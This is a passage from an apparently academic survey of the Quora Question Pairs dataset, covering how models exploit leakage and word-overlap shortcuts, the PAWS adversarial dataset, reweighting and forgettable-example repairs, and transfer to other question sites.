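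Sharma and colleagues attribute the losses to vocabulary, because the separate sets contain different words and their linear models ignore any word that wasn't in the training data. That must be part of the reason, but the experiment can't separate the effect of unfamiliar words from the loss of familiar questions. The tree-based models are a useful control because they don't depend on particular words or questions. Their scores held steady, which suggests that the new test pairs were not inherently harder.

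Stronger models also lose accuracy when the training and test sets share no questions. Mussmann, Jia and Liang (2020), in *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, on QQP. It reached 91.5% on the usual GLUE split and 84.4% on a split with no shared questions. Recurring questions don't explain the whole seven-point drop, because the second split also had a smaller training set (257,000 pairs against 364,000) and a test set more evenly balanced between the two labels.

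In such a division, if one pair contains questions A and B and another contains B and C, all three questions have to go into the same set. Mussmann and colleagues therefore kept together all questions that Quora had paired, whether as duplicates or not. In *Augmented SBERT*, Thakur, Reimers and colleagues (2020) instead deleted the overlaps from an existing division, which is simpler but discards pairs.

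Sharma and colleagues preferred the random division to the stricter one, arguing that people do ask the same questions repeatedly and a working system would encounter them again. They have a point, since a system on Quora would compare each new question with old ones, many of which might have been in its training data. But the new question's wording would usually not have been, and finding an exact repeat doesn't require a language model. A more realistic test, in between the two divisions, would pair a question from the training data with a new one. The strict division is clearly the right choice for testing whether a model has learned to recognise duplicates in general.

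### Pairs of identical questions

Using separate questions for training and testing stops a program from recognising individual questions, but it can still learn what often-repeated questions tend to sound like. To see whether a neural network had absorbed the bias in either form, Zhang and colleagues trained an LSTM on QQP, then tested it on 517,970 pairs made by matching every distinct question in the training set with itself. The right answer is always "duplicate", which would be very easy for a program that really compared the two texts.

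When each question was paired with itself, the LSTM got 89.46% right and classified about 54,600 questions as different from themselves. It also gave lower scores to questions that occur only once in the corpus than to those that recur, matching the pattern in Quora's labels.

The network's design makes this possible. It uses the same weights to turn each question into a vector, then passes the two vectors and their product to a small classifier. If the classifier received only the difference between the vectors, its input would be zero for every pair of identical questions, and it would give them all the same output. Because it receives the vectors themselves, its output can also depend on the question itself.

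Rare questions may differ in other ways, such as having more misspellings or unusual words, so the lower scores alone are not conclusive. The test also used questions from the training data, so it cannot show whether the network memorized individual questions or learned a general style. In either case, the network has learned the pattern. A better test of the cause is to change the training so that the leakage features no longer predict the label, and see whether the errors decrease.

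### Weighting the pairs

Zhang and colleagues did this by giving some pairs more weight than others. They imagine a larger pool of pairs in which the leakage features are unrelated to the label. Each pair has a text x, a label y (1 for duplicate, 0 for not), leakage features l and an intention S, which is 1 if the compilers wanted a duplicate when they came to the pair and 0 if they wanted a non-duplicate. The compilers keep a pair only if its label matches the intention, so the corpus consists of the pairs for which S = y.

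The method needs two assumptions about the pool:

P(Y | L) = P(Y)

P(S | X, Y, L) = P(S | L)

Capital letters stand for variables, and lowercase letters for their values in a particular pair. The top line means that duplicates are equally common whatever values the leakage features take. The bottom line means that the compilers' intention depends only on those features, so once they are known, the text and the label make no further difference to it.

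Let p be the share of duplicates in the pool, and let s be P(S = 1 | l), the chance that the compilers wanted a duplicate given features l. A pair with those features enters the corpus as a duplicate with probability ps, and as a non-duplicate with probability (1 − p)(1 − s). Among the corpus pairs with features l, the share of duplicates is therefore

q = ps / [ps + (1 − p)(1 − s)]

Researchers can estimate q, because it concerns only pairs they have. They choose a value for p and solve for s:

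s = q(1 − p) / [q(1 − p) + p(1 − q)]

The chance that a pair survived the selection, P(S = y | l), is s for a duplicate and 1 − s for a non-duplicate. Its weight is one divided by that chance:

w = 1 / P(S = y | l)

A pair that had one chance in ten of getting into the corpus thus stands for ten pairs in the pool.

Suppose duplicates and non-duplicates are equally common in the pool, so p = 0.5. The formula then reduces to s = q. If the leakage features predict "duplicate" with probability 0.9, a duplicate gets a weight of 1/0.9, or 1.11, and a non-duplicate gets 1/0.1, or 10. About 900 of every 1,000 such pairs in the corpus would be duplicates and 100 would be non-duplicates. After weighting, each group has a total weight of 1,000, so the features no longer help predict the answer.

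Zhang and colleagues prove that this weighting works for any measure of error. Selection multiplies the frequency of each kind of pair by its chance of survival, and weighting divides it by the same number, so the two cancel. The average error on the weighted corpus therefore equals the average error on the pool, up to a constant factor. The proof requires that both assumptions hold, that the survival chances are known exactly, and that none of them is zero.

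In practice they had to estimate the chances, so they divided the data into 100 parts and predicted q for the pairs in each part using random forests trained on the other parts. They chose p so that duplicates and non-duplicates kept their original shares of the total weight, and they scaled the weights to an average of 1. The weights ranged from 0.51 to 4,953.17. One pair therefore counts as much as thousands of ordinary ones, and a slight error in an estimate close to zero changes a weight enormously.

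Wrong labels make this worse. The method gives a high weight to pairs whose labels contradict their leakage features, such as a "not duplicate" pair with many shared neighbours. Some of these pairs are real exceptions, which the method is right to emphasise, but others are probably labelling mistakes, which are common in QQP, and the method emphasises them just as strongly.

### What the weighting achieved

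Zhang and colleagues trained the LSTM with and without the weights and averaged the results of ten runs. They tested both versions on the identical pairs, on MSRP, on SICK, and on QQP, which they scored both with and without the weights.

| Test | Trained without weights (%) | Trained with weights (%) |
|---|---|---|
| QQP, ordinary scoring | 83.97 | 82.90 |
| QQP, weighted scoring | 78.76 | 80.11 |
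| Identical questions | 89.46 | 92.62 |
| MSRP | 51.94 | 56.77 |
| SICK (relatedness) | 64.95 | 66.05 |

On the ordinary test, the model trained with weights scored about one point lower than the one trained without them, as expected if the unweighted model benefited from the bias. With weighted scoring, the model trained with weights scored higher. Weighted scoring also lowered the score of the random forest that used only leakage features from 79.63% to 54.40%, compared with 51.62% for always giving the more common answer. The weights therefore remove most of the leakage from the test, but not quite all.

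The weighted model's win on the weighted test is not very informative, because its training and the test were adjusted in the same way. The other three tests matter more. The gain of just over three points on identical questions supports the view that the leakage features caused some of the errors, since the weights depend only on those features. The weighted model still failed on about 38,000 of the pairs.

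The MSRP result is weaker than it looks. Both models score below the 66.5% that Zhang and colleagues report for labelling every pair a paraphrase. That baseline is for the MSRP test set and the models' scores are for the whole corpus, but the share of paraphrases in the whole corpus is unlikely to be ten points lower. The improvement from 51.94% to 56.77% may show that the weighted model does less badly on MSRP, but it does not show that the model can recognise paraphrases in news reports.

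Another, simpler explanation for part of the gains is that the model had become more likely to answer "duplicate". That would improve its results on MSRP, where about two-thirds of the pairs are paraphrases, and on the identical pairs, which are all duplicates, even if it compared sentences no better than before. Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent this by keeping the total weights of the two labels in their original proportion, but that does not guarantee that the model answers "duplicate" equally often on other text. On SICK, where the labels are almost evenly balanced, the gain was only 1.1 points. Measuring how well each model ranks the pairs, regardless of its cut-off for "duplicate", would have shown whether this explanation was right.

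### Whether real labels are independent of the leakage features

The method treats every connection between the label and the leakage features as an artifact of Quora's sampling. For shared neighbours this can't be entirely true, because two duplicates of the same question should also be duplicates of each other.

Suppose the corpus pairs questions A and B with the same question C. In QQP, 37% of pairs are duplicates, so if the labels of A–C and B–C were independent, both would be "duplicate" in about 14% of cases (0.37 × 0.37), and A and B would then be duplicates too. Mussmann and colleagues put the share of duplicates among all possible pairs of questions at about 1 in 190,000 in the test portion they set aside. Even this rough calculation shows that two questions paired with the same third question are far more likely than two random ones to mean the same thing.

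How often a question appears may also carry some real information. A question that thousands of people want answered will have more duplicates on the site than an obscure one, however the pairs are sampled. Weighting the corpus to make the label independent of frequency removes this information along with the sampling bias.

The assumption about what the compilers intended is also doubtful. Quora chose some negative pairs because their questions were about similar topics, so the text of the questions presumably affected which pairs were selected in ways that three counts cannot capture.

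Zhang and colleagues admit that they cannot say how far their assumptions hold for QQP, or how their imagined pool relates to the real world. They argue that the pool is closer to reality than the raw corpus, and the better results on other data give this some support. Weighted accuracy is therefore useful as a second check on a model, but not as an estimate of how the model would do on Quora.

### The pairs that Quora left out

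Weighting can only change the importance of pairs that are in the corpus, so, as Mussmann and colleagues point out, it can't make up for kinds of negative example that are missing altogether. Most question pairs on a real site are unrelated, but QQP contains few such pairs, so a model trained on it gets little practice at rejecting them.

They tested the consequence by pairing every question in their test portion with every other, which gave about 8.5 billion pairs, of which 43,413 were duplicates. They counted two questions as duplicates if a chain of Quora's duplicate labels connected them. Every question occurs equally often in such a test, so a model can't use frequency to guess which pairs are duplicates. They could not run the models on all the pairs, so they estimated the number of errors from a sample in which similar questions were overrepresented.

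BERT, RoBERTa and two related models had scored between 79.6% and 84.4% on Quora's own pairs. When Mussmann and colleagues set each model's cut-off so that it found a fifth of the true duplicates, at most 3.5% of the pairs it flagged were duplicates. The best average over all cut-offs was 2.4%.

Only 3.5% of the pairs the model flagged were duplicates, partly because duplicates are so rare. The model wrongly flagged only about 3 in every 100,000 non-duplicates. Still, some of the errors were absurd. One model confidently matched a question about overcoming seasonal affective disorder with "How do I solve puberty problem?" It also matched a question about life in the year 10,000 with one about India's new 2,000 rupee notes.

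Since the labels came from chains, some apparent errors might have been duplicates that Quora had never paired. Mussmann and colleagues checked by hand 100 of their best model's apparent errors on a separate development set. The model was in fact wrong in 72% of the cases with similar questions and 92% of the others, and correcting for this raised its estimated precision only from 8.2% to 9.5%.

They then trained BERT instead on duplicates and non-duplicates drawn at random from all possible pairs of training questions. This set was slightly smaller than the original and contained fewer duplicates, yet average precision rose from 2.4% to 16.4%. The missing negatives were evidently a large part of the problem. The model's design mattered about as much. Another version of BERT turns each question into a vector separately and judges the pair only by the angle between the two vectors. Trained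 on Quora's original pairs, it reached 15.4%. Unlike the LSTM that rejected identical questions, this version can use a question's content only to measure its similarity to the other question.

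## Word overlap as a substitute for meaning, and results on other question data

The leakage features in the previous section depend on which questions Quora paired. A classifier can also use the text itself as a shortcut, by counting the words two questions share. Shared words are real evidence that two questions mean the same thing, since people who ask the same thing often use the same words. But QQP contains very few pairs in which this evidence is badly misleading, so a classifier can score well without learning how word order affects meaning.

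### Why overlap pays on QQP

A common measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of distinct words two questions share divided by the number of distinct words across both. "How does one cook broccoli?" and "What are the best ways to cook broccoli?", a duplicate pair from QQP, share two words out of eleven, which gives 0.18. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of Contextual Embeddings for Low-Resource Duplicate Question Detection* (Rochette, Yaghoobzadeh and Hazen, 2019) reports an average index of 0.468 for duplicates in QQP and 0.302 for non-duplicates. Pairs with more words in common are generally more likely to be duplicates, though the broccoli pair is an exception.

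The hardest cases for this rule are questions that use the same words in a different order. "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" have a Jaccard index of 1 but opposite meanings. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) reports about 1,000 pairs in QQP with identical words, of which only 20% are non-duplicates. A classifier that calls every such pair a duplicate therefore makes about 200 errors in 404,000 pairs, too few to affect its score noticeably and probably too few for it to learn anything about word order.

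Some of the 200 aren't even real exceptions, such as the mislabelled pair "What bird is this?" and "What is this bird?"

The Gradient's *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived* (2019) recommends shuffling the words in a dataset to check whether the task requires their order. If a model that ignores word order does about as well as the others, a good score on that dataset is no evidence that a model uses word order. Zhang, Baldridge and He tested a bag-of-words model, which comes close to this check because it represents a question only by the words and two-word phrases it contains. It scored 83.2% on QQP, compared with 90.5% for BERT. That difference of about seven percentage points includes everything BERT gained from sentence structure and from pretraining on Wikipedia and thousands of books.

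### Building PAWS

Zhang, Baldridge and He created PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling) to provide many pairs that have nearly the same words but often differ in meaning, which QQP lacks. They used a program to swap words within sentences from QQP and Wikipedia.

The program first labels every word with its part of speech, and marks the names of people, places and organisations. The labels form a template. "Flights from New York to Florida", for example, has two slots for places. The program fills the slots from left to right with words of the right type from the same sentence, using each word once, so the new sentence has exactly the same words as the old one. As it fills them, it keeps the 100 partial sentences that a language model trained on a billion words ranks highest.

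From the finished sentences it takes the best one that differs from the original. It keeps this sentence, s′, only if it sounds nearly as natural as the original sentence, s:

LM(s′) ≥ LM(s) − 3

Here LM is the logarithm of the probability the language model assigns to the sentence. If the logarithms are natural, the new sentence can be at most about 20 times less probable than the original. Zhang, Baldridge and He also removed nearly all the pairs that only turned "A and B" into "B and A". About 3% of the sentences passed these filters, leaving 16,280 pairs from QQP and 50,000 from Wikipedia.

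Annotators then read each new sentence without seeing its source and accepted, corrected or rejected it. Of the 16,280 sentences from QQP, they accepted 10,699 and corrected 3,626, mostly for small grammatical errors. Five raters then judged whether the two sentences in each remaining pair had the same meaning. Zhang, Baldridge and He kept only the pairs on which at least four raters agreed, so PAWS leaves out unclear cases. One dropped pair consisted of a question about why 20th-century music is so different from 21st-century music and the same question with the centuries swapped. Three of the five raters thought these were different questions.

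Swapping words mostly produces sentences with different meanings. To get more paraphrases, Zhang, Baldridge and He also translated Wikipedia sentences into German and back into English. They took the five best translations in each direction, which gives up to 25 new versions of a sentence, and selected versions with most of the same words, often in a different order. Five raters also judged these pairs and labeled 94.9% of them paraphrases. Translation worked poorly on Quora's questions, so the QQP part of PAWS contains only swapped pairs.

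That part, PAWS-QQP, has 12,665 pairs, with 11,988 for training and 677 for development (the set researchers normally use to tune a model). It has no separate test set, so the published scores are for the development pairs. The main Wikipedia part has 65,401 pairs, and another 30,397 swapped Wikipedia pairs serve as extra training data.

### What BERT and simpler models did

Zhang, Baldridge and He trained six models on QQP and tested them on PAWS-QQP, then trained them again with the PAWS-QQP training pairs added. The figures in the table are percentages of correct answers.

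| Model | Trained on QQP, tested on QQP | Trained on QQP, tested on PAWS-QQP | Trained on both, tested on PAWS-QQP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 83.2 | 29.0 | 30.0 |
| BiLSTM | 86.3 | 34.8 | 57.6 |
| ESIM | 85.3 | 38.9 | 66.5 |
| DecAtt | 87.8 | 33.3 | 67.4 |
| DIIN | 89.2 | 32.8 | 83.8 |
| BERT | 90.5 | 33.5 | 85.0 |

The BiLSTM processes each question in both directions and turns it into a vector. ESIM also uses a BiLSTM but passes both vectors to another network. DecAtt matches the words of one question with those of the other, ignoring word order. DIIN compares the questions phrase by phrase.

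An accuracy of 33.5% on a question with two possible answers looks worse than guessing. How bad it is depends on the share of duplicates among the 677 pairs. In PAWS-QQP as a whole the share is 31.3%, but the development set has slightly fewer, as one can work out from a repeat of the experiment. Chen, Ji and Evans (2020), in *Pointwise Paraphrase Appraisal is Potentially Problematic*, published both the accuracy and the F1 score of two models trained on QQP. F1 combines the share of flagged pairs that are duplicates with the share of duplicates that the model finds:

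F1 = 2t / (2t + e)

where t is the number of duplicates the model recognised and e is its total number of errors. Their bag-of-words model had an accuracy of 28.21%, or 191 right answers and 486 wrong ones. Its F1 score was 44.01%, which makes t equal to 191. All of its right answers were therefore duplicates, and it did not recognise a single non-duplicate. It had almost certainly answered "duplicate" every time, which means that 191 of the 677 pairs, or 28.2%, are duplicates.

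BERT's accuracy in the same experiment was 32.94% and its F1 score was 42.68%. By the same arithmetic, it recognised 169 of the 191 duplicates but only 54 of the 486 non-duplicates. It called about nine out of ten pairs duplicates, and got 32 more pairs right than a program that always answers "duplicate" would. So BERT had learned from QQP that questions with the same words are duplicates, and it applied that rule to a set in which most such pairs aren't.

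A program that always answers "not duplicate" would score 71.8% on these pairs. After training on PAWS (the right-hand column of the table), BERT and DIIN score well above this figure, but ESIM and DecAtt still score below it. Part of their gain may come from answering "not duplicate" more often.

Zhang, Baldridge and He also measured how well each model ranks the pairs, using the area under the precision-recall curve, which doesn't depend on the model's cutoff between the two answers. A random ranking would score about 28%. BERT rose from 35.1% to 83.1%, so it had become better at distinguishing duplicates from non-duplicates. ESIM and DecAtt reached about 50%, which suggests that they had learned something too. The bag-of-words model went from 27.1% to 27.3%, no better than chance.

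The bag-of-words model had the same 12,000 extra examples as BERT but learned almost nothing from them, because its representation of a question discards nearly all information about word order and more examples can't restore it. BERT was able to use word order but failed at first because training on QQP had almost never required it. Results on the Wikipedia pairs are consistent with this. DecAtt, which also ignores word order, scored 57.1% there, close to the bag-of-words model's 55.8%. Its score rose to 68.6% when Zhang, Baldridge and He gave it word vectors that reflect the rest of the sentence.

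The extra training did not reduce BERT's accuracy on QQP, which stayed at 90.5%. This is useful in practice, since one model can handle both sets. But it also means that the QQP score is the same for a model that fails when words change places and for one that handles most such cases.

DIIN finished 1.2 points behind BERT, although it has only about 590,000 parameters and BERT has more than 100 million. It was not pre-trained on a large body of text, and apart from ready-made word vectors, it learned only from QQP and PAWS. A good score on PAWS evidently does not require much general knowledge of language.

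### Quirks of PAWS itself

In PAWS, the method used to create a pair is correlated with its label, which a model could exploit. Raters called 67% of the swapped QQP pairs and 88% of the swapped Wikipedia pairs non-paraphrases, whereas nearly all the translated pairs were paraphrases. Translation often replaces a word, so that one sentence says a musician "formed" a band and the other says he "founded" it, while swapping only changes the word order. A model trained on the Wikipedia part might therefore learn to treat a synonym as a sign of a paraphrase and two exchanged names as a sign of a non-paraphrase.

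Zhang, Baldridge and He reduced this problem by combining the two methods. If a swap changes a sentence's meaning and a translation preserves it, the swapped and translated versions form a new non-paraphrase pair with both exchanged words and synonyms. This weakens the connection between how a pair was made and its label but doesn't remove it. In another experiment they labelled 656,000 pairs automatically by assuming that every swap changes the meaning and every translation keeps it. Pre-training on these labels raised the BiLSTM's accuracy on the Wikipedia test from 71.1% to 80.8%, and BERT's from 90.4% to 91.9%. Labels based only on how a pair was made are therefore accurate enough to be useful for pre-training.

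*ParaFusion* (2024), which describes a newer paraphrase dataset, calls a considerable portion of PAWS noisy but the labelled portion high-quality. The criticism therefore seems to apply to the automatic labels, not the pairs that people judged.

About 8% of the PAWS training pairs consist of two identical sentences, because annotators sometimes corrected a swapped sentence back to its original form. Zhang, Baldridge and He removed these pairs from the development and test sets but kept them for training, explaining that a model trained without them would give identical sentences a low similarity score. The identical pairs help keep a model trained on PAWS from learning the opposite of QQP's shortcut and treating identical words as a sign of different meanings.

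The swapping method also restricts which sentences can appear. A sentence must contain at least two words or names of the same type, and must still sound natural after they change places. This favours sentences about things like flights between two cities or people looking over each other's shoulders. Many ordinary ways of changing a question's meaning, such as adding "not" or replacing Bangalore with Pune, never occur in a swapped pair. A high score on PAWS is therefore good evidence that a model can handle swapped words, but only weak evidence of its other abilities.

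Models also lose accuracy when they are trained on one part of PAWS and tested on the other. DIIN trained on QQP alone had a ranking score of 46.0% on the Wikipedia pairs. Adding PAWS-QQP to its training raised this to 70.5%, and adding Wikipedia pairs instead raised it to 92.9%. On PAWS-QQP, DIIN scored 58.5% after training with the main set of Wikipedia pairs and 77.8% after training with pairs from PAWS-QQP itself. Some of what DIIN learned about word order therefore carries over to other text, but much of it is specific to Quora questions or to Wikipedia sentences.

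The PAWS-QQP scores may also be a little too high because some questions may appear in both the training and development sets. These sets follow an existing division of QQP, and Thakur and colleagues had to delete questions that appeared in more than one part of what seems to be the same division. Zhang, Baldridge and He made sure that the Wikipedia sets share no source sentences, but they mention no such check for PAWS-QQP.

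### Repairs without new examples

A dataset like PAWS takes a lot of human labour to make, and helps only with a weakness that somebody has already noticed. In *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019) tried to repair BERT using only the pairs already in QQP. They wanted to find the minority of pairs that contradict the shortcuts, without knowing the shortcuts in advance.

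To do this, they trained a simple model on QQP for five rounds and recorded which pairs it got right after each round. They called a pair "forgettable" if the model got it right and later got it wrong, or never got it right. A bag-of-words model had 71,116 forgettable pairs, about 18% of the training set. Such a model relies on shared words, so its difficult pairs tend to be those in which shared words are misleading. In the whole training set, the average Jaccard index was 0.51 for duplicates and 0.34 for non-duplicates. Among the forgettable pairs, it was 0.48 for duplicates and 0.49 for non-duplicates, so overlap no longer indicated the label.

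They then fine-tuned BERT on all of QQP in the usual way, and after that on the forgettable pairs alone, with smaller adjustments. They repeated this with larger models and with XLNet, another pre-trained language model from 2019. None of the models was trained on PAWS pairs.

| Model | QQP before (%) | QQP after (%) | PAWS-QQP before (%) | PAWS-QQP after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, base | 90.9 | 89.0 | 34.5 | 48.8 |
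| BERT, large | 91.2 | 88.3 | 36.0 | 54.4 |
| XLNet, base | 90.9 | 88.2 | 37.1 | 55.2 |
| XLNet, large | 89.2 | 87.8 | 48.4 | 65.2 |

Another method gives BERT less confident targets on pairs that a deliberately biased model finds easy. It raised accuracy on PAWS-QQP from 34.3% to 39.8% and lowered accuracy on QQP about as much as the forgettable pairs did. The forgettable pairs therefore did better than that method, but they improved the standard BERT model only a little more than a quarter as much as 12,000 PAWS pairs did. The result also varied between runs by about five points either way.

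None of the repaired models reached the 71.8% that comes from always answering "not duplicate". The additional training may mainly have made them more reluctant to call a pair a duplicate. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues found a similar effect in an experiment on inference between sentences. Before the training on forgettable examples, BERT could already separate many of the pairs, but only with a very high cut-off. The training moved the best cut-off to the normal place. They did not publish this analysis for QQP, so it's unclear how much of the improvement on PAWS has the same cause.

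Mislabelled pairs are a problem here, as they are for weighting, because they will often count as forgettable and BERT will then train on them three more times. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues suggest that noisy labels may explain part of the lower accuracy on QQP, but they mean the labels used to score the models.

After fine-tuning on the same QQP questions, the large XLNet model got 48.4% on PAWS-QQP before any repair, 14 points more than the standard BERT model. What a model learns from QQP therefore depends partly on what the model was like before fine-tuning.

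### Problems with judging one pair at a time

Chen, Ji and Evans criticise the task used in QQP, PAWS and similar datasets, where a model gives a yes or no answer about a single pair. They call this pointwise evaluation. A real system usually has to find the best match for a new question in a large store of old ones. That requires scores that can be compared across pairs, and a model can label most pairs correctly without producing such scores.

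They ran some very simple tests on BERT after fine-tuning it on QQP. When they reversed the order of the two questions, BERT changed its answer for 3.7% of the pairs, although order doesn't affect whether two questions are duplicates. When they paired questions with themselves, BERT called 2.4% of the pairs non-duplicates, even though the right answer is obvious. The LSTM in the previous section did far worse, rejecting about a tenth of its identical pairs.

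Chen and colleagues attribute both errors to BERT reading the two questions as one sequence, in which they have different positions. Training BERT on both orders of every pair only halved the number of answers that changed with the order. Adding identical pairs to the training data eliminated the errors on identical questions. Training with PAWS-QQP also reduced those errors, to 0.54%, probably because that dataset contains identical pairs, but it did not make BERT less sensitive to question order.

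Their bag-of-words model passed both tests perfectly, and they conclude that BERT can do worse than a bag of words on simple tasks. This is true but not very telling, because the bag-of-words model compares two lists of words by the angle between their vectors and so cannot fail these tests. It also can't distinguish a good person who becomes bad from a bad person who becomes good.

The experiment that bears most directly on search compares the score of a pair from QQP with the score of its first question paired with itself. In 30.5% of cases, BERT scored a duplicate higher than the identical question. A search that returned one of these duplicates would still have found a right answer, so Chen, Ji and Evans make the result sound worse than it is when they describe it as preferring a randomly selected sentence. A non-duplicate scored higher than the identical question in only 0.97% of cases.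 On PAWS-QQP, the figures were 41.9% for duplicates and 43.2% for non-duplicates, so the scores would be nearly useless for choosing the best match there.

### Prompted models and contamination

All of these scores come from models from 2019 or earlier, so they do not show the limits of current language models. Most people now use such models by describing a task in words, and the description affects the result. *PARAPHRASUS* (2024), a benchmark that includes a multilingual version of PAWS, reports tests of prompts that expressed different notions of a paraphrase. Without examples in the prompt, the choice of notion changed both how strictly the models judged paraphrases and how well they did overall. Adding two positive and two negative examples from PAWS made the models stricter.

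A stricter model will usually do better on PAWS-QQP, where 72% of the development pairs are non-duplicates, and may do worse on a set with more duplicates. An accuracy figure for a prompted model therefore means little without the wording of the prompt and separate results for duplicates and non-duplicates.

Tests can also be contaminated, meaning that their questions and answers were in the model's training data. The labelled pairs of QQP and PAWS have been public for years, and developers train language models on enormous amounts of internet text, so a model may have already seen the pairs it is tested on. That doesn't prove that a particular model has memorised them, but it makes a high score hard to interpret. A researcher could check by applying the PAWS method to questions written after the model's training data ends. If the model did much better on the published pairs than on equally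 difficult new ones, memory would be a likely reason.

### From one question site to another

PAWS is an artificial test. A more practical one is to train a program on Quora's questions and use it on another site. In *Adversarial Domain Adaptation for Duplicate Question Detection*, Shah, Lei and colleagues (2018) did this with an LSTM on four technical Stack Exchange forums (AskUbuntu, SuperUser, Apple and Android) and on Sprint, a set of customer questions that annotators had rephrased.

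Users of these sites mark only some of the duplicates, so a few pairs that count as non-duplicates are really duplicates. Shah and colleagues chose a measure that is less sensitive to these missing labels. The score is the average share of duplicates the program finds as the share of non-duplicates it wrongly flags rises from 0% to 5%. A perfect program gets 1 and a random one gets 0.025.

| Site tested | Trained on Quora | Trained on AskUbuntu | Trained on SuperUser | BM25, no training |
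|---|---|---|---|---|
| AskUbuntu | 0.446 | – | 0.730 | 0.644 |
| SuperUser | 0.624 | 0.908 | – | 0.765 |
| Apple | 0.543 | 0.828 | 0.828 | 0.747 |
| Android | 0.443 | 0.692 | 0.770 | 0.681 |
| Sprint | 0.786 | 0.917 | 0.928 | 0.956 |

BM25 is a standard search-engine formula that scores two texts by the words they share, giving rare words more weight. It needs no labelled pairs, yet on all five sites it beat the network trained on thousands of labelled Quora pairs. Someone running a technical forum in 2018 would have been better off using BM25.

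Shah and colleagues then tried to make the network less dependent on the site. While training it to recognise duplicates, they also trained it to produce question vectors that a second network could not use to identify a question's site. This improved the score for transfer between Stack Exchange sites by an average of 5.6% over the better of the two simpler methods. It made almost no difference for transfer from Quora, where the score remained at 0.446 on AskUbuntu and rose only to 0.460 on Android.

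They connect this with how much phrasing the sites share. By their measure, AskUbuntu and Android shared about 84% of three-word phrases, but Quora and AskUbuntu shared only 33%. Across the pairs of sites, this share had a correlation of 0.94 with how well their method worked. By this explanation, Quora is a poor source because people write differently there.

Thakur and colleagues repeated the comparison using only the titles of the questions. They trained SBERT, a version of BERT that turns each question into a separate vector, and Quora was again the worst source for AskUbuntu and SuperUser. Oddly, all six plain SBERT results that involve Quora, as source or test site, lie between 0.495 and 0.505. Some software rescales this measure so that a random program gets 0.5. If they used such software, SBERT had learned nothing from Quora that helped on the other sites, and their figures are not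 comparable with those of Shah and colleagues.

They improved the results by fine-tuning an ordinary BERT model on Quora, using it to label pairs from the other site, and then training SBERT on those labels. This raised the score from 0.501 to 0.602 on AskUbuntu and from 0.505 to 0.875 on Sprint. They attribute the large gain on Sprint to the wide range of topics on Quora. That may be right, but Sprint is also the site where simple word matching works best.

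### Different topics or different negatives

Rochette and colleagues doubted that unfamiliar wording was the main problem. They continued BERT's original word-prediction training on unlabelled questions from AskUbuntu, then fine-tuned the model on labelled pairs from another site. If wording were the main problem, the extra training should have removed most of it.

Academia, a Stack Exchange site about university life, served as a comparison. Its vocabulary overlaps even less with AskUbuntu's than Quora's does, with a Jaccard index of 0.085 against 0.123. The table gives scores on AskUbuntu for each source of labelled pairs.

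| Source of labelled pairs | BERT | BERT with extra AskUbuntu text |
|---|---|---|
| AskUbuntu | 0.899 | 0.923 |
| SuperUser | 0.779 | 0.870 |
| Academia | 0.601 | 0.854 |
| Quora | 0.515 | 0.609 |

With the extra text, questions about university life were almost as useful as questions about computers, while Quora remained far behind. Rochette and colleagues attribute this gap to the choice of non-duplicates. In the Stack Exchange sets, these are random pairs, which have almost no words in common. Their average Jaccard index on AskUbuntu is 0.03, compared with 0.16 for duplicates. Quora's non-duplicates, at 0.30, share more words than AskUbuntu's duplicates. A model trained on Quora learns to distinguish between similar questions, but is then tested on picking out the few similar questions from thousands of unrelated ones.

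This fits the earlier finding that BERT got much better at searching among all pairs once it was trained with random negatives. It also means that the transfer scores depend both on whether the model can handle another site's questions and on whether non-duplicates were chosen in the same way for both corpora. Academia has an advantage here because its users and AskUbuntu's mark duplicates by the same procedure and write a longer description under each title. To isolate the effect of the negatives, one would have to replace Quora's non-duplicates with random pairs, train again, and see whether the score on AskUbuntu rises.

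A later experiment suggests that Quora's labels are more useful than these results imply. Yaghoobzadeh, Rochette and Hazen (2020), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Through Memorization*, used the BERT model with the extra AskUbuntu text but did not fine-tune it on labelled pairs. Instead, they had it turn every labelled Quora pair into a vector. For each new pair from AskUbuntu, they looked up the 100 labelled pairs with the most similar vectors and calculated

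score = (total similarity of the neighbours labelled "duplicate") / (total similarity of all 100 neighbours)

If all the neighbours are equally similar and 30 of them are duplicates, the score is 0.30. On AskUbuntu, this method reached 0.800 with Quora's pairs, compared with 0.609 for fine-tuning on the same pairs. With SuperUser's pairs, the improvement was much smaller, from 0.870 to 0.908.

Both methods used the same labelled Quora pairs. Fine-tuning changes BERT's weights to suit the distinctions that matter on Quora, and some of those changes seem to make it perform worse on other data. The lookup leaves BERT unchanged and uses Quora's labels only where a similar pair exists. A poor transfer score after fine-tuning is therefore evidence about what that model learned from QQP, but it does not show that the corpus is useless for questions on other sites.

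## What word-importance methods show about classifiers trained on question pairs

Tests on other data can reveal that a classifier depends on something peculiar to Quora, but they rarely identify which words matter. Attribution methods address this more directly by scoring how much each word of the input moved the classifier towards or away from its answer on a single prediction. For a classifier trained on QQP, the scores should in principle show whether it relies on the meaning of the questions or on patterns specific to Quora.

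### Dividing a prediction among its words

One way to compute word-importance scores uses a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing a group's winnings among its players according to what each contributed. The method treats the words as players and the change in the classifier's output as their winnings.

Suppose a classifier gives a pair of questions a 90% chance of being duplicates, and only the words "lose" and "weight" affect the result. With both words hidden, the chance is 40%. With only "lose" visible it is 50%, and with only "weight" visible it is 60%. If "lose" appears first, it adds 10 points and "weight" then adds 40. In the other order, "weight" adds 20 points and "lose" adds 30. A word's Shapley value is its average contribution over both orders:

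φ(lose) = ½ [v(lose) − v(neither)] + ½ [v(both) − v(weight)]

where v is the output when only those words are visible. "Lose" gets 20 points and "weight" gets 30, which together account for the whole rise from 40% to 90%. Twenty words have more than two quintillion possible orders, so in practice programs average over a random sample of them.

Other methods define importance differently. Gradient methods measure how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in a word's vector. Integrated gradients averages this sensitivity along a path from a blank input to the real one. LIME repeatedly hides random sets of words and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. These methods can give the same word very different scores. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a film review containing the word "eastwood". For the same BERT classifier, one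 method gave that word the highest score in the sentence, two gave it the lowest, and a fourth put it in the middle.

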